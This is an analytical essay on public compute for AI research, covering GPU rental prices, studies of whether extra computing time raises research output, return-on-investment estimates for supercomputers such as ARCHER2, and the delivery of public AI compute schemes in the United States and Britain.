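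A queue for free computing time is weak evidence of how much researchers value it. A group that could do something useful with 100,000 GPU-hours might be willing to pay no more than $50,000 for them, when they would cost $274,000 at October's market price. The group will still apply, because a proposal takes only a few days' work, and it may ask for 150,000 hours if it expects the panel to trim every request. A scheme that receives requests for three times as many hours as it has may therefore need much less than three times the capacity.

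Computing time can be valuable even when researchers won't pay for it, because some have no budget and most of the value of published research goes to other people. A funder could find out more by offering successful applicants a choice between machine time and half its market value in cash for other research costs. Those who took the cash would show that they valued the time at less than half its market price. India's scheme already provides a weaker test, since its users pay at least 60 per cent of the bill and so have some reason to request only what they need.

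### Private ways round the shortage

Competition among sellers has grown. EconoTimes found 34 companies advertising H100s in October 2026, and Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 specialised cloud companies, known as neoclouds. This competition should keep prices down when chips are plentiful, but it helps less in a shortage because most sellers depend on the same chip maker.

Investors have also begun to pool demand. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own start-ups in July 2026, and some venture capital funds reserve machines and rent them to the companies they back. A university laboratory gains nothing from these arrangements unless it founds a company.

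National Compute, a new American company, is open to more people. It combines capacity from several cloud providers in one network, and customers can pay only for what they use or reserve more for a large project. It has secured 750 megawatts and aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030, according to Antena 3. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300 chips, so 750 megawatts could run about 360,000, far more than in the US pilot. If National Compute delivers, small teams could avoid long contracts, but they would still need money for computing time. The company gives each public-sector user $100 in credits, enough to run one H100 for a day and a half.

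Some researchers can pay to use a model that a company runs instead of renting chips. The average price of using models this way fell 39 per cent between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), though part of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models. A political scientist who wants to sort a million speeches by subject now needs only a modest budget and no GPUs. Nearly half the papers that Hao and colleagues classified were about running finished models, so many AI researchers could benefit too. Paid access does not help researchers who study how training shapes a model or who need to alter its inner workings.

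Unused company chips are a less promising source. The opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) blames them for holding back innovation, but the 95% figure is hard to reconcile with companies paying more that year even for six-year-old chips. A bank's idle GPUs are also of little use to a university if the bank won't let outsiders into its systems. AI companies that now sublet their surplus chips are adding more to the supply that researchers can rent.

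### Which shortages will last

Shortages in the rental market come and go. SemiAnalysis compares the shortage of 2026 with one in 2023 and 2024, and the rent of an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour between them. Even a quickly built public machine such as Isambard-AI takes nearly two years, so a government that orders one at the height of a shortage could easily open it during a glut. For start-ups and academics who need only a few GPUs for a short time, vouchers or a block of reserved hours would arrive sooner, and the government could stop buying them when the shortage ended.

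Researchers who need hundreds of linked chips have a more lasting problem. Even at the lowest rent, the 60-day run on 64 H100s would have cost $157,000, and a serious study might need ten such runs. Epoch AI says that much of the world's AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the total and may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, their demand may keep up the price of large, well-connected clusters the next time other prices fall. Few researchers need such clusters, but ordinary grants are too small to pay for them and most universities have nothing comparable.

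Institutions with no cluster also face a lasting shortage, but it would cost much less to fix. Buying an eight-A100 machine for each of the 30 German universities of applied sciences that have no cluster would cost under $6 million at 2024 prices. Some would not use the machine, and those that did would also need to hire someone to keep it running.

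## Whether more compute produces better research

A shortage of compute is worth fixing only if researchers do better work when they have more of it. Researchers with more compute tend to publish more and are cited more, but this is weak evidence that compute improves research, because funding panels try to give compute to the best researchers.

Suppose 100 laboratories apply for time on a supercomputer that makes no difference to their work. Fifty strong laboratories publish ten papers a year each, and fifty weaker ones publish five. The panel awarding the time can partly tell them apart, so it chooses 40 strong laboratories and 10 weak ones. The winners then average nine papers a year and the losers six, and someone who only compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that the supercomputer raised output by half.

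Statisticians call this selection bias. Comparing laboratories with similar past records reduces it, but a panel also considers things that no database contains, such as how good the new idea is. The bias can also make compute look less useful than it is, if the most ambitious projects need the most compute and take years to produce one paper. A convincing study therefore needs differences in compute that are unrelated to the quality of the project.

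### A formula that cut everyone's award

XSEDE, a network of American research supercomputers that the National Science Foundation funded from 2009 to 2022, accidentally created differences in computing time between projects. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) used these differences to estimate how extra computing time affects a project.

Researchers applied to XSEDE every quarter and used test runs to show how much compute they needed. A committee of about 60 scientists judged each request on its merits and recommended an amount. Its members did not learn how much computing time was available until they had finished their individual reviews. They accepted about 70 per cent of requests, and most of the others succeeded in a later quarter.

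For most of the period, the recommended awards exceeded what the machines could supply. Staff first moved projects from crowded machines to similar ones with room, then applied a formula that reduced the awards until the total fitted. The formula cut large awards by more than small ones and favoured projects with NSF grants. Otherwise, the size of the cut depended on how busy the machines were. A project that needed 10 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for one hour) might get 9.5 million in a quiet quarter and 6 million in a busy one, however good it was.

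The estimate takes four steps. Boudou and McKeon first divided each project's award by the committee's recommendation, which gave the share of its needs that the project received. A tenth of the projects got 59 per cent or less, and at least a quarter got everything. Next they counted the papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it, an average of 6.4 for each of 711 projects. They then compared projects in the same field that had started in the same year, which left 523 projects with something to compare them to. Their equation was:

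ln(papers) = 0.902 × share received + 0.280 × ln(amount recommended) − 0.070 × share of funding from NSF + an allowance for field and starting year

Finally, they checked whether the cuts were unrelated to merit. The share a project received had no detectable link with its leader's seniority, type of university, or earlier papers and citations. Researchers who had asked for far more than the committee thought they needed did not receive a larger or smaller share either.

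### Fifteen per cent or six

Boudou and McKeon's main claim is that 10 per cent more compute leads to 15 per cent more papers, but their own tables imply a gain of about 9 per cent. Their equation predicts the logarithm of the number of papers, and raising the share of a project's compute needs that is met by 10 percentage points adds 0.0902 to that logarithm. They appear to have calculated the effect of going from none of the needed compute to all of it, which is 146 per cent more papers, and divided by ten. This overstates the effect because the gains compound, like interest in a savings account. The same error seems to explain their claim that moving from 59 to 100 per cent of a project's needs raises output by 60 per cent, when the equation gives 45 per cent.

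Ten percentage points is also different from 10 per cent, since a project that goes from having 80 to 90 per cent of the compute it needs gets 12.5 per cent more. In an appendix table based on a direct measure of compute, a 10 per cent increase is associated with about 6 per cent more papers, with a statistical margin of error from roughly 2 to 10 per cent.

The difference matters because a 15 per cent gain would be more than proportional. If that relationship held at every scale, doubling a project's compute would nearly triple its papers, and a scheme could raise total output by giving all its computing time to a few projects. More than proportional gains can occur when a project achieves nothing below some threshold, as with a simulation that is useless unless it runs to the end. They are implausible as a general rule, because researchers still need time to design the experiments and write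 the papers.

A gain of 6 per cent fits the more usual pattern of diminishing returns. The average project used 35.7 million core-hours to produce 6.4 papers, or about 5.6 million per paper. At the 6 per cent rate, one more paper would take about 9 million. Larger projects also produced fewer papers per core-hour. Projects for which the committee recommended twice as much time published only about a fifth more papers. This alone does not justify favouring small projects, since one very large simulation may be worth more than several small ones.

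### More papers, but better ones?

Boudou and McKeon also used software to pick out the main concepts in each paper's abstract. When a project received 10 percentage points more of the compute it needed, each of its papers covered about 4 per cent more concepts, and other project leaders used those concepts about 6 or 7 per cent less often. Researchers with more compute apparently moved to less crowded subjects.

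Their other findings on topics are weaker. They report that the paper with the newest ideas in each project drew on concepts about four years more recent. That is again the effect of going from 0 to 100 percent, and an increase of 10 percentage points gives about five months. They also found that each project's most exploratory paper contained slightly more concepts that were new to the researcher. But both results concern the most extreme paper in a project, and a project with more papers will usually have a more extreme one, just as the tallest of ten people is usually taller than the tallest of five.

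The same problem affects the result on citations. Only citations to each project's least-cited paper fell significantly, by about 6 per cent for each 10 percentage points, and the least-cited of many papers will usually have fewer citations than the least-cited of a few. Average citations and the standing of the journals did not change significantly. The simplest reading is that more compute produced more papers of about the same quality. Citations may undervalue some of them, because a paper on an unpopular subject has fewer potential readers.

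The size of the effect remains uncertain. The count includes only papers linked to XSEDE, so a group with a larger award may have moved work there from its university's cluster rather than done more research. Boudou and McKeon think this unlikely, because users told them that university clusters were too small. They also had to exclude from the estimate any projects for which they found no papers.

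Renewals are a more serious problem. XSEDE gained several machines in 2021, and cuts to allocations became small. A project that began in 2017 and kept renewing until 2022 would have received a larger share of the computing time it needed than one that stopped before 2021, and would also have had more years to publish. Controlling for the total amount recommended removes some of this bias, but probably not all of it.

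The study also offers little evidence about AI. Its largest groups of projects were in materials research and biophysics. Only two of the ten most-used machines were listed as GPU systems, and they supplied between 5 and 6 per cent of the ten machines' computing. A language-model laboratory that needs GPUs may gain either more or less from extra compute than a materials scientist would.

These figures come from the October 2024 version of the paper. A June CV (Boudou 2026) lists it as under revision for *Organization Science*, so the final numbers may differ.

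### Papers that used more GPUs

Studies of AI research have had to rely on correlations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by a team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, compares papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. To estimate computing power, the team multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest reported setup by the speed of the chip. Only 5,360 of the 13,921 papers reported enough detail to do this. The citation analysis used the 2,194 of these that had appeared by 2023, to allow time for citations to accumulate.

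The fifth of papers with the most GPU power had between 84 and 90 per cent of the reported GPU power but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. About 14.5 per cent of them were among the most-cited tenth of papers, against 9.1 per cent of the rest. After allowing for topic, year, conference and team size, a paper with ten times the GPU power ranked about 3.5 places higher among 100 papers on the same topic from the same year. Also allowing for the earlier record of the team and institution reduced the gain only slightly. But when papers were ranked against their wider field, the gain was just over one place and could have been due to chance.

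For a research funder, 3.5 places is a poor return on ten times the hardware, but the true effect could be larger. The measure records which machine a team had and not how long it ran, so eight GPUs count the same whether the team used them for an hour or a month. Errors like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The comparison also includes only papers accepted at a leading conference, so it misses any effect compute has on whether a paper gets accepted.

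Hao and colleagues also report that, among 6,517 papers, those with more GPUs had a better chance of acceptance, but they collected rejected papers from only one of their eight conferences. They found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one when they also counted the speed of the chips. They acknowledge that money, reputation and professional networks probably explain part of the link. A Google paper, for example, has more GPUs behind it than most university papers and also has a famous name on it.

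### Five million papers

The most dramatic claims come from *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025), which found that papers combining AI with a supercomputer were "up to" five times as likely as an ordinary paper to be in the top 1 per cent by citations. The study identified more than five million AI papers published since 2000 by searching for 203 technical terms. It counted a paper as having used a supercomputer if the acknowledgements contained words such as "supercomputing", which was true of about 25,000 of the AI papers. Tests at two universities suggested that this method caught 62 to 70 per cent of the papers that had used a supercomputer, with no false positives.

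The fivefold figure applies to biochemistry and genetics, where 5 per cent of the combined papers reached the top 1 per cent. In most other fields the share was above 2 per cent. These raw comparisons do not adjust for who wrote the papers.

Bianchini and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that at least five later papers reused within five years. They adjusted for the number of authors, their earlier citations, and the prestige of their university and journal, among other things. The predicted chance of introducing such a term was about 5 per cent for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 per cent for those that used one, and 16 per cent for those that used both.

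Even so, most supercomputers admit users only after experts have read their proposals, and earlier citations are a crude measure of the experts' judgement. The XSEDE data allow a rough check, because chance decided part of the award. Raising a project's allocation from 59 to 100 per cent of its needs changed its average citations by between a fall of 24 per cent and a rise of 8 per cent. The comparison is not exact, since having access to a supercomputer at all may matter more than having a bit more time on one, but it suggests that much of the fivefold advantage comes from which researchers get access.

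### Universities that own a supercomputer

Another approach is to compare whole universities. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues at Clemson University, 2014) compares American institutions that had a machine on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with those that did not. It estimates each department's efficiency, meaning how much the department produced compared with the best departments that had similar resources. According to HPCwire, a news site for the supercomputing industry, the study covered 212 institutions and counted papers and doctorates as output, and staff numbers and new graduate students' test scores as resources.

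Chemistry departments at universities with a TOP500 machine were twice as efficient as those at other universities, and civil engineering departments were 35 per cent more efficient. Physics departments also gained, but computer science, economics and English departments did not.

History departments were also more efficient at universities with a supercomputer, though few historians are likely to have used one, which casts doubt on the study's other results. A more likely explanation is that universities rich enough to buy a supercomputer also have better libraries, lighter teaching loads and more research money, none of which the study's list of resources includes. English and economics departments showed no gain, which counts somewhat in the study's favour, since wealth should have helped them too. The computer science result is too old to be of much use in judging AI research, because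 few departments trained large neural networks at the time.

Apon had earlier compared each university with its own past, which controls for lasting differences between universities, such as reputation. Universities that invested in a supercomputer won more NSF money and published more than their historical average, according to the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*. The gains faded within two years if the university did not keep investing. The machines may have quickly become outdated, or universities may buy supercomputers in good years, when they are hiring star researchers and winning grants anyway.

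### Putting a price on the benefits

Return-on-investment studies add up the monetary value of everything a machine makes possible and divide it by the cost. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, did this for Britain's national supercomputer with a team from the consultancy London Economics. EPSRC, a research council that helps fund the machine, commissioned the work. Herr estimated a benefit of £8.30 for every £1 of public money, with a plausible range of £4.60 to £24.10.

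The study compares ARCHER2 with two alternatives, in which the research councils either fund no national supercomputer or keep the previous machine, ARCHER1, running.

| | ARCHER2 against no machine | ARCHER1 against no machine | ARCHER2 against ARCHER1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spillovers | £3,720m | £1,243m | £2,476m |
| All benefits | £4,266m | £1,464m | £2,802m |
| Cost of the machine | £100m | £57m | £43m |
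| Cost of research grants | £412m | £161m | £251m |
| Benefit for each £1 | £8.30 | £6.70 | £9.50 |

Spillovers, which nobody observed directly, make up 87 per cent of the benefits. Their estimated size depends on assumptions about what academic research is worth to the economy, a value that Herr calls "inherently difficult" to estimate.

The comparison with no machine matters just as much. It treats £412 million of research grants as money that the government would otherwise have saved, and attributes all the spillovers from the research to ARCHER2. The research councils would probably have spent much of that money on other science with spillovers of its own, so only the difference should be attributed to ARCHER2.

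If the grants would have been spent on research anyway, the return on the £100 million ARCHER2 machine depends almost entirely on the share of spillovers that would have been lost without it.

| Share of spillovers lost without ARCHER2 | Spillovers for each £1 spent on the machine |
|---|---|
| 1% | £0.37 |
| 2.7% | £1.00 |
| 10% | £3.73 |
| 50% | £18.67 |

A supporter can fairly point out that 2.7 per cent is a low threshold, but this calculation does not show whether ARCHER2 meets it, which is why estimates like Boudou and McKeon's matter.

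Herr also estimates a return of £5.20 for each £1 spent on the machine, excluding spillovers. This figure includes the value of training students who later work in industry and the money researchers saved by not renting from a cloud company. That saving is real only if they would have paid the cloud price. For work that could not have run on the cloud, Herr's team valued the extra citations that ARCHER2 papers received compared with similar papers. This method introduces selection bias again, because the panel chose the projects.

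The table also implies that the extra money spent on ARCHER2 brought a higher return than the money spent on ARCHER1. That is the opposite of the diminishing returns in the XSEDE data, although a newer machine also does more work for each pound.

Other studies use a production function, an equation that relates what an organisation produces to the resources it uses. A Purdue University dissertation, *The Value Proposition of Campus High-Performance Computing Facilities to Institutional Productivity*, applies one to university computing centres. This method avoids guessing the value of each benefit separately. But if universities that are already successful buy more compute, the estimated effect of compute will be too high.

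People who estimate the value of research computing often work in it. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents new tools for making such estimates, and four of its five authors work for university computing organisations. They know the data better than outsiders do, but their employers benefit from a high estimate.

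### Counting projects and students

Officials more often report how many people or projects a scheme has served, such as the US pilot's total of more than 800 projects. Herr's study counts over 2,100 papers, 27,486 citations, and more than 2,650 students and postdoctoral researchers who have used ARCHER2.

These numbers show that people used the machines, but not what they would have done otherwise. Some would have written an equally good paper by using a university cluster, renting GPUs or choosing a different question. Officials can also raise a count without adding compute. If the US pilot split the same machines among twice as many teams, its total would double, but each team would have half as much compute.

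Totals of grant money are even more misleading. XSEDE cost $257 million and supported more than $6 billion of funded research over ten years. The $6 billion is what other programmes spent on research that used XSEDE, so it is also a cost, and the ratio of 23 to one is not a return. Success stories have a similar weakness. XSEDE helped to process data for LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, but a project that important might well have found another computer.

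### A lottery for computing time

Boudou and McKeon describe the ideal experiment, which would give each project a random amount of compute, up to what it needs. A public scheme could come close without funding bad proposals. The panel would accept the best applications and reject the worst as usual, then draw lots among those in the middle, which it can barely tell apart. The winners and losers would be alike on average, including in ways nobody can measure, so any later difference between them would come from the compute.

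Australia's national scheme now turns away more than half of its applicants, and many near the cut-off must be about as good as those who succeed, so there would be enough to draw from. A second design would randomly give each accepted project 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the computing time it needs. Schemes that already cut awards to fit supply could do this at no extra cost.

The evaluators would need to count all of each group's papers, so that moving work from one machine to another did not look like a gain. They should also ask experts who do not know which groups won the draw to judge a sample of papers, since the XSEDE results suggest that extra compute may change the kind of research more than its citations. They would also have to wait for any effect to appear. The number of papers from African universities rose by about 65 per cent after high-speed internet arrived, but the increase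 took three or four years to appear, according to a summary on an economist's web page, *Published & Forthcoming Papers*.

A third group of applicants could receive cash worth the same as the computing time. That would test the claim that researchers would do better with a grant they could spend freely, which studies of compute alone cannot test.

The main practical difficulty is sample size, because some projects produce one paper and others dozens. XSEDE projects averaged 6.4 papers with a standard deviation of 9.3, so a simple lottery would need about 830 winners and 830 losers to have a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise in papers. Boudou and McKeon's original data covered only 1,063 XSEDE projects. Detecting a 50 per cent rise would take about 130 on each side. A scheme with 100 near-equal applicants a year could detect the larger effect in under three years but would need 17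 years to detect the smaller one. Comparing each group with its own earlier output would reduce the numbers needed, and several countries could pool their results.

Applicants who lose a lottery for compute may also get it another way. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) met 84 per cent of the requests for CPU time on its machines that year. It notes that many groups without an award still use as much compute as the minimum award provides, by keeping jobs in the queue and accepting longer waits. In such a system, comparing a lottery's winners with its losers would measure the value of guaranteed access, which is less than the value of having any access.

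Schemes that won't use lotteries could publish their panels' scores, so that economists can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The prices researchers would pay are another kind of evidence, and Boudou and McKeon are working with the economist Kyle Myers on a study of a marketplace for supercomputing access.

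## Whether governments can deliver compute well

Public compute helps researchers only if it opens while they still need it and keeps running until they finish. Governments have achieved this quickly in some places and failed to achieve it in others.

| Scheme | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha, New York | Governor's announcement, January 2024 | Opened in 2024 | Under a year |
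| Empire AI Beta, New York | State approved the money, July 2025 | Opened in August 2026 | 13 months |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | First concept, 2023 | Opened in summer 2025 | Just under two years |
| National AI Research Resource, US | Pilot began, January 2024 | Permanent operations centre, September 2026 | 32 months |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | First announced, 2023 | Service due to start in 2027 | About four years |
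| CalCompute, California | Law passed, 2025 | No machine yet | Unknown |

In Bristol and New York, a university was ready to host the machine and the money came early. Politicians delayed the Edinburgh and Californian schemes, and governments' budget procedures have similarly delayed the EU's gigafactories.

### From pilot to permanent office in the United States

The National AI Research Resource pilot was due to end in January 2026, two years after it began, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was still inviting bids then to run a permanent operations centre. The call closed in February, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. NSF named the supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas as the operators in September.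 The pilot continued in the meantime, so researchers kept their access, but those planning three-year projects in 2025 could not have counted on that.

According to NSF, the new centre will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the federal agencies and more than 25 private partners that supply machines and models. Its budget is $35 million over five years, enough to rent fewer than 300 H100s continuously over that period at the October 2026 price. The official task force had wanted $2.6 billion for the full programme. NSF has made the coordinating office permanent, but the chips still come from other agencies' budgets and company donations.

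A second programme also leaves the hardware to others. In summer 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI infrastructure hubs. State governments, universities, companies and philanthropists will pay for the machines, while NSF will fund coordination, technical staff and training for university teachers.

That division makes some sense. Donors like to pay for computers but seldom for the engineers who help biologists adapt their programs to run on them, and local partners have a reason to look after a machine they bought. But a state with no rich university or generous donor will struggle to pay for the hardware, even though NSF's stated reason for the programme was that access is so uneven across the country.

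NSF's funding has also been unsteady lately, and teams that lose their grants have little use for computing time. From April 2025, the agency cancelled large numbers of grants after reviews by the Department of Government Efficiency. Government Executive reported that some covered AI topics such as detecting deepfakes.

### New York builds while California waits

New York started with a small machine, Empire AI's Alpha, which opened in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation, a research charity, and has supported more than 130 projects, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. The state approved $40 million for a second machine, Beta, in July 2025, according to BABL AI's *Governor Hochul Announces $40 Million to Launch Empire AI Beta Supercomputer* (2025). RPI, a member university, told its researchers to expect Beta in late April 2026, but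 it opened in August.

Beta is a smaller upgrade over Alpha than the official description suggests. The governor's office says Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity. Alpha has 192 GPUs and Beta has 288, so most of the gain would have to come from faster chips. UAlbany, another member university, promises training "up to 7x" faster in its guide for researchers, *Empire AI Beta*.

The two machines have a total of 480 GPUs, shared by ten institutions. Russell Wald, who runs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that even the best-equipped universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs. New York's universities therefore share roughly what one rich university might have to itself. More than 300 projects were waiting for Beta when it opened.

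The third machine, Gamma, needs its own building, which will cost $74.5 million according to MacLennan's *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5-million supercomputing facility at University at Buffalo*. Officials broke ground in November 2026 (WXXI News, *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus*, 2026), and the state expects to finish by the end of 2027. The schedule is tight, but researchers will still have Alpha and Beta if it slips, which is a strong argument for building in stages.

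California passed a law in 2025 to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud platform, but has not built it. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, says the platform should have its own expert staff and be inside the University of California if possible. A consortium of 14 people must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027. However, the consortium cannot form until the legislature funds it, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group that was still lobbying for the money in May 2026.

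In August, California's register of official reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed the plan's January deadline but no filing date. Volunteers have asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to write the plan themselves. Even if the plan arrived on time, the debate over a construction budget would only be beginning.

Some Californian colleges have stopped waiting for CalCompute and are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, as Echelman (2026) reported in November in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*. This should help their staff and students sooner, but it does little for the start-ups and non-profit researchers CalCompute was also meant to serve.

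### Britain's two speeds

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced an exascale supercomputer for Edinburgh, able to do at least a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. The Labour government shelved the plan, worth about £800 million, soon after it took office in 2024. The two parties then argued at length over whether anyone had ever set the money aside (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). In 2025 Labour promised Edinburgh a new national supercomputer.

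The delay matters because ARCHER2, the existing national machine, is near the end of its life. It stops in 2026 and its successor starts in 2027, according to *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain shares out research computing. UKRI is spending £19.5 million to enlarge Cirrus, a smaller Edinburgh machine that some scientists may be able to use in the gap.

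The AI Research Resource went much faster. In July 2024 Isambard-AI in Bristol was still under construction, and Dawn in Cambridge offered early users about 400 Intel chips. A year later the programme opened with 5,448 Nvidia chips at Isambard-AI, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

London Economics, which evaluated this first stage for the government, called the speed "remarkable". It counted 414 projects at 43 universities, and about two-fifths of users said their access had led to new innovations, products or services. The dates support the praise for speed, but the users' opinions are weaker evidence because people who receive something free rarely complain about it.

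A companion report put the return on Britain's AI computing at £6 for every £1 of public money. The computing has been in full operation for little more than a year, so most of that benefit must be a forecast. London Economics also produced the £8.30 estimate for ARCHER2, which depended heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the machine.

In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the Cambridge site's capacity sixfold by spring, using AMD chips (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). DSIT, the science department, presented the choice of AMD as a way to avoid relying on one type of technology. The programme now uses chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so a team that moves between machines may have to rewrite parts of its software.

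The UK government aims to make the AI Research Resource at least 20 times larger by 2030 and has committed £1 billion to this, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost roughly £41,000 per chip. Adding 19 times its capacity for £1 billion would mean paying less than £10,000 per H100-equivalent, under a quarter of that price. Newer chips do more calculations for the money, so the target may be feasible, but the budget leaves little for buildings, power connections and staff.

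A government-commissioned forecast by the consultancy Technopolis does not help in choosing the right size. It puts current British demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, according to Salmon, and estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced computing. Meeting the lower figure would take 3.8 million H100s running all year, over a fifth of the world's AI chips. Fifteen per cent of it would be about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. At least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong. The forecast that demand will reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 starts from the same estimate of current demand.

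London Economics found that the machines could meet demand at first, but that new users, especially start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI fund, were beginning to strain their capacity.

### Owning or renting

A government that buys a computer pays for it whether or not anyone uses it, so the cost of a useful hour depends on how busy the machine is. For a single chip the sum is:

cost per GPU-hour = (purchase price + running costs over its life) ÷ (8,760 × years of use × utilisation)

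Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which a GPU is used. Suppose a GPU costs $45,000 installed, including its share of the network and building, and $5,000 a year to run.

| Years of use | Utilisation | Cost per useful GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | $2.00 |
| 5 | 60% | $2.66 |
| 5 | 40% | $4.00 |
| 3 | 80% | $2.85 |
| 1.5 | 80% | $4.99 |

On these assumptions, a public owner pays less than October's rental price of $2.74 an hour if the machine is busy at least 58 per cent of the time for five years. Spreading the purchase over five years at the British Treasury's 3.5 per cent rate adds only a little interest, raising the cost from $2.00 to $2.14 an hour.

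Isambard-AI offers a rough check on the assumed price. It cost £225 million, or about $300 million, and runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*. The cost works out at about $55,000 per chip, more than the table assumes. But at 90 per cent utilisation over five years, with the same $5,000 a year for running costs, an hour on one chip would cost only about $2.03. So Ball was probably right to expect a public cloud to be cheaper than renting, at least when the machine is this busy.

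Owning can quickly become more expensive than renting. One-year rental contracts for H100s cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that price, the machine in the table would have to be busy 94 per cent of the time for five years to match the cost of renting. The choice between buying and renting therefore depends partly on whether a government expects rents to stay up or fall.

Demand that comes and goes favours renting. Suppose a country's researchers need 3,000 GPUs all year and another 2,000 for three months before the big conferences. The extra chips would be busy a quarter of the time, so owning them would cost $6.39 per hour of use, more than twice the rental price. The cheapest arrangement is to own the 3,000 and rent the rest, provided the market has chips to spare in those months.

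Britain may be moving towards such a mixture, since in July 2026 it added a call for "cloud access" to its *AI Research Resource* (2026) guidance. Renting well also takes skill, and an agency that does not know what it paid last year is badly placed to bargain. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that officials in 22 of 24 agencies relied mainly on past purchasing records when making decisions about cloud services. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the office has made many recommendations for improving those records.

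### What old chips are worth

With rents at $2.74 an hour and 80 per cent utilisation, owning AI chips becomes cheaper than renting them after a little over three years of use. Martens warns that a gigafactory would need new chips after a year and a half, which implies a cost of $4.99 an hour, nearly twice the market price. If he were right, almost no government should own AI chips. But buyers who got H100s soon after the 2022 launch have already passed the break-even point.

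This does not settle the question for chips that governments buy now. At the $1.70 rent of late 2025, an owner would have needed six and a half years to break even. The dispute about chip life is therefore largely about future rents, which nobody has forecast well. A government can partly protect itself by buying for users who would be content with an old chip.

Bede, a public machine shared by eight universities in northern England, has older V100 chips that are under-used, while researchers ask for more time on its newer chips than it can supply. The V100s are two generations older than the H100 but remain capable, particularly for very precise arithmetic, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026).

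Old public chips thus become expensive mainly because they sit idle. A machine that is 90 per cent busy for three years and 40 per cent busy for the next two costs $2.28 per useful hour, against $1.78 if it had stayed at 90 per cent. Opening late also raises the cost. If the chips spend the first of their five years in an unfinished building, an hour that would have cost $2.00 costs $2.32.

### Sharing out the hours

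Most public machines are free to use, so their operators choose between users by other means, usually peer review. At DiRAC, Britain's computing service for theoretical physics and astronomy, reviewers assess about 67 applications a round and judge the science and the need for computing separately. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed officials and operators at seven British organisations, who said a review could take 60 to 100 person-hours and the whole cycle lasted months. The study concludes that this paperwork limits growth more than the hardware does.

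Reviewing applications is worthwhile for large awards, but for small ones it is cheaper to grant access and monitor use. Britain's AI Research Resource gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Renting that much H100 time would cost about $27,000. On the next access route, which offers larger awards, UKRI withholds the full award until a project has shown that it can use the machine, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. This rule reduces what applicants gain by inflating their requests.

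Credits are an allowance of machine time that a project can use when it likes. DiRAC's credits expire every quarter, and it investigates small projects that use less than 50 per cent of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 per cent. This keeps the machines full, but it also gives groups with leftover credits an incentive to run unnecessary jobs near the end of a quarter. In the American ACCESS programme, researchers can exchange credits between machines at rates based on speed tests, so they don't have to apply again when a better machine opens.

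Isambard-AI doesn't charge users, although prices would ration computing time without a committee. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that a fee would exclude some socially valuable projects. In a May 2026 survey, 87 per cent of users said they could not have done their work without free access. Users have an interest in keeping access free, but the figure is high enough to suggest that most would have done less without it.

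His reason applies well to academics but less well to companies, which receive about a quarter of the machine's time. At 90 per cent utilisation, their share is nearly 11 million GPU-hours a year, worth $29 million at October's price. On the assumption above, the whole machine would cost about $27 million a year to run. Charging companies even half the market rate would pay for much of the electricity and staff, and firms that did not need the time would stop asking for it. Start-ups with no revenue would lose out unless the government waived the fee for those that publish their results.

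### How scheduler settings become policy

Once users have their allocations, a program called a scheduler determines whose job runs next. Many research machines use one called Slurm, which scores each waiting job on factors such as how long it has waited, how little its owner has used the machine lately and how large the job is. Administrators choose a weight for each factor, and the score is the weighted sum.

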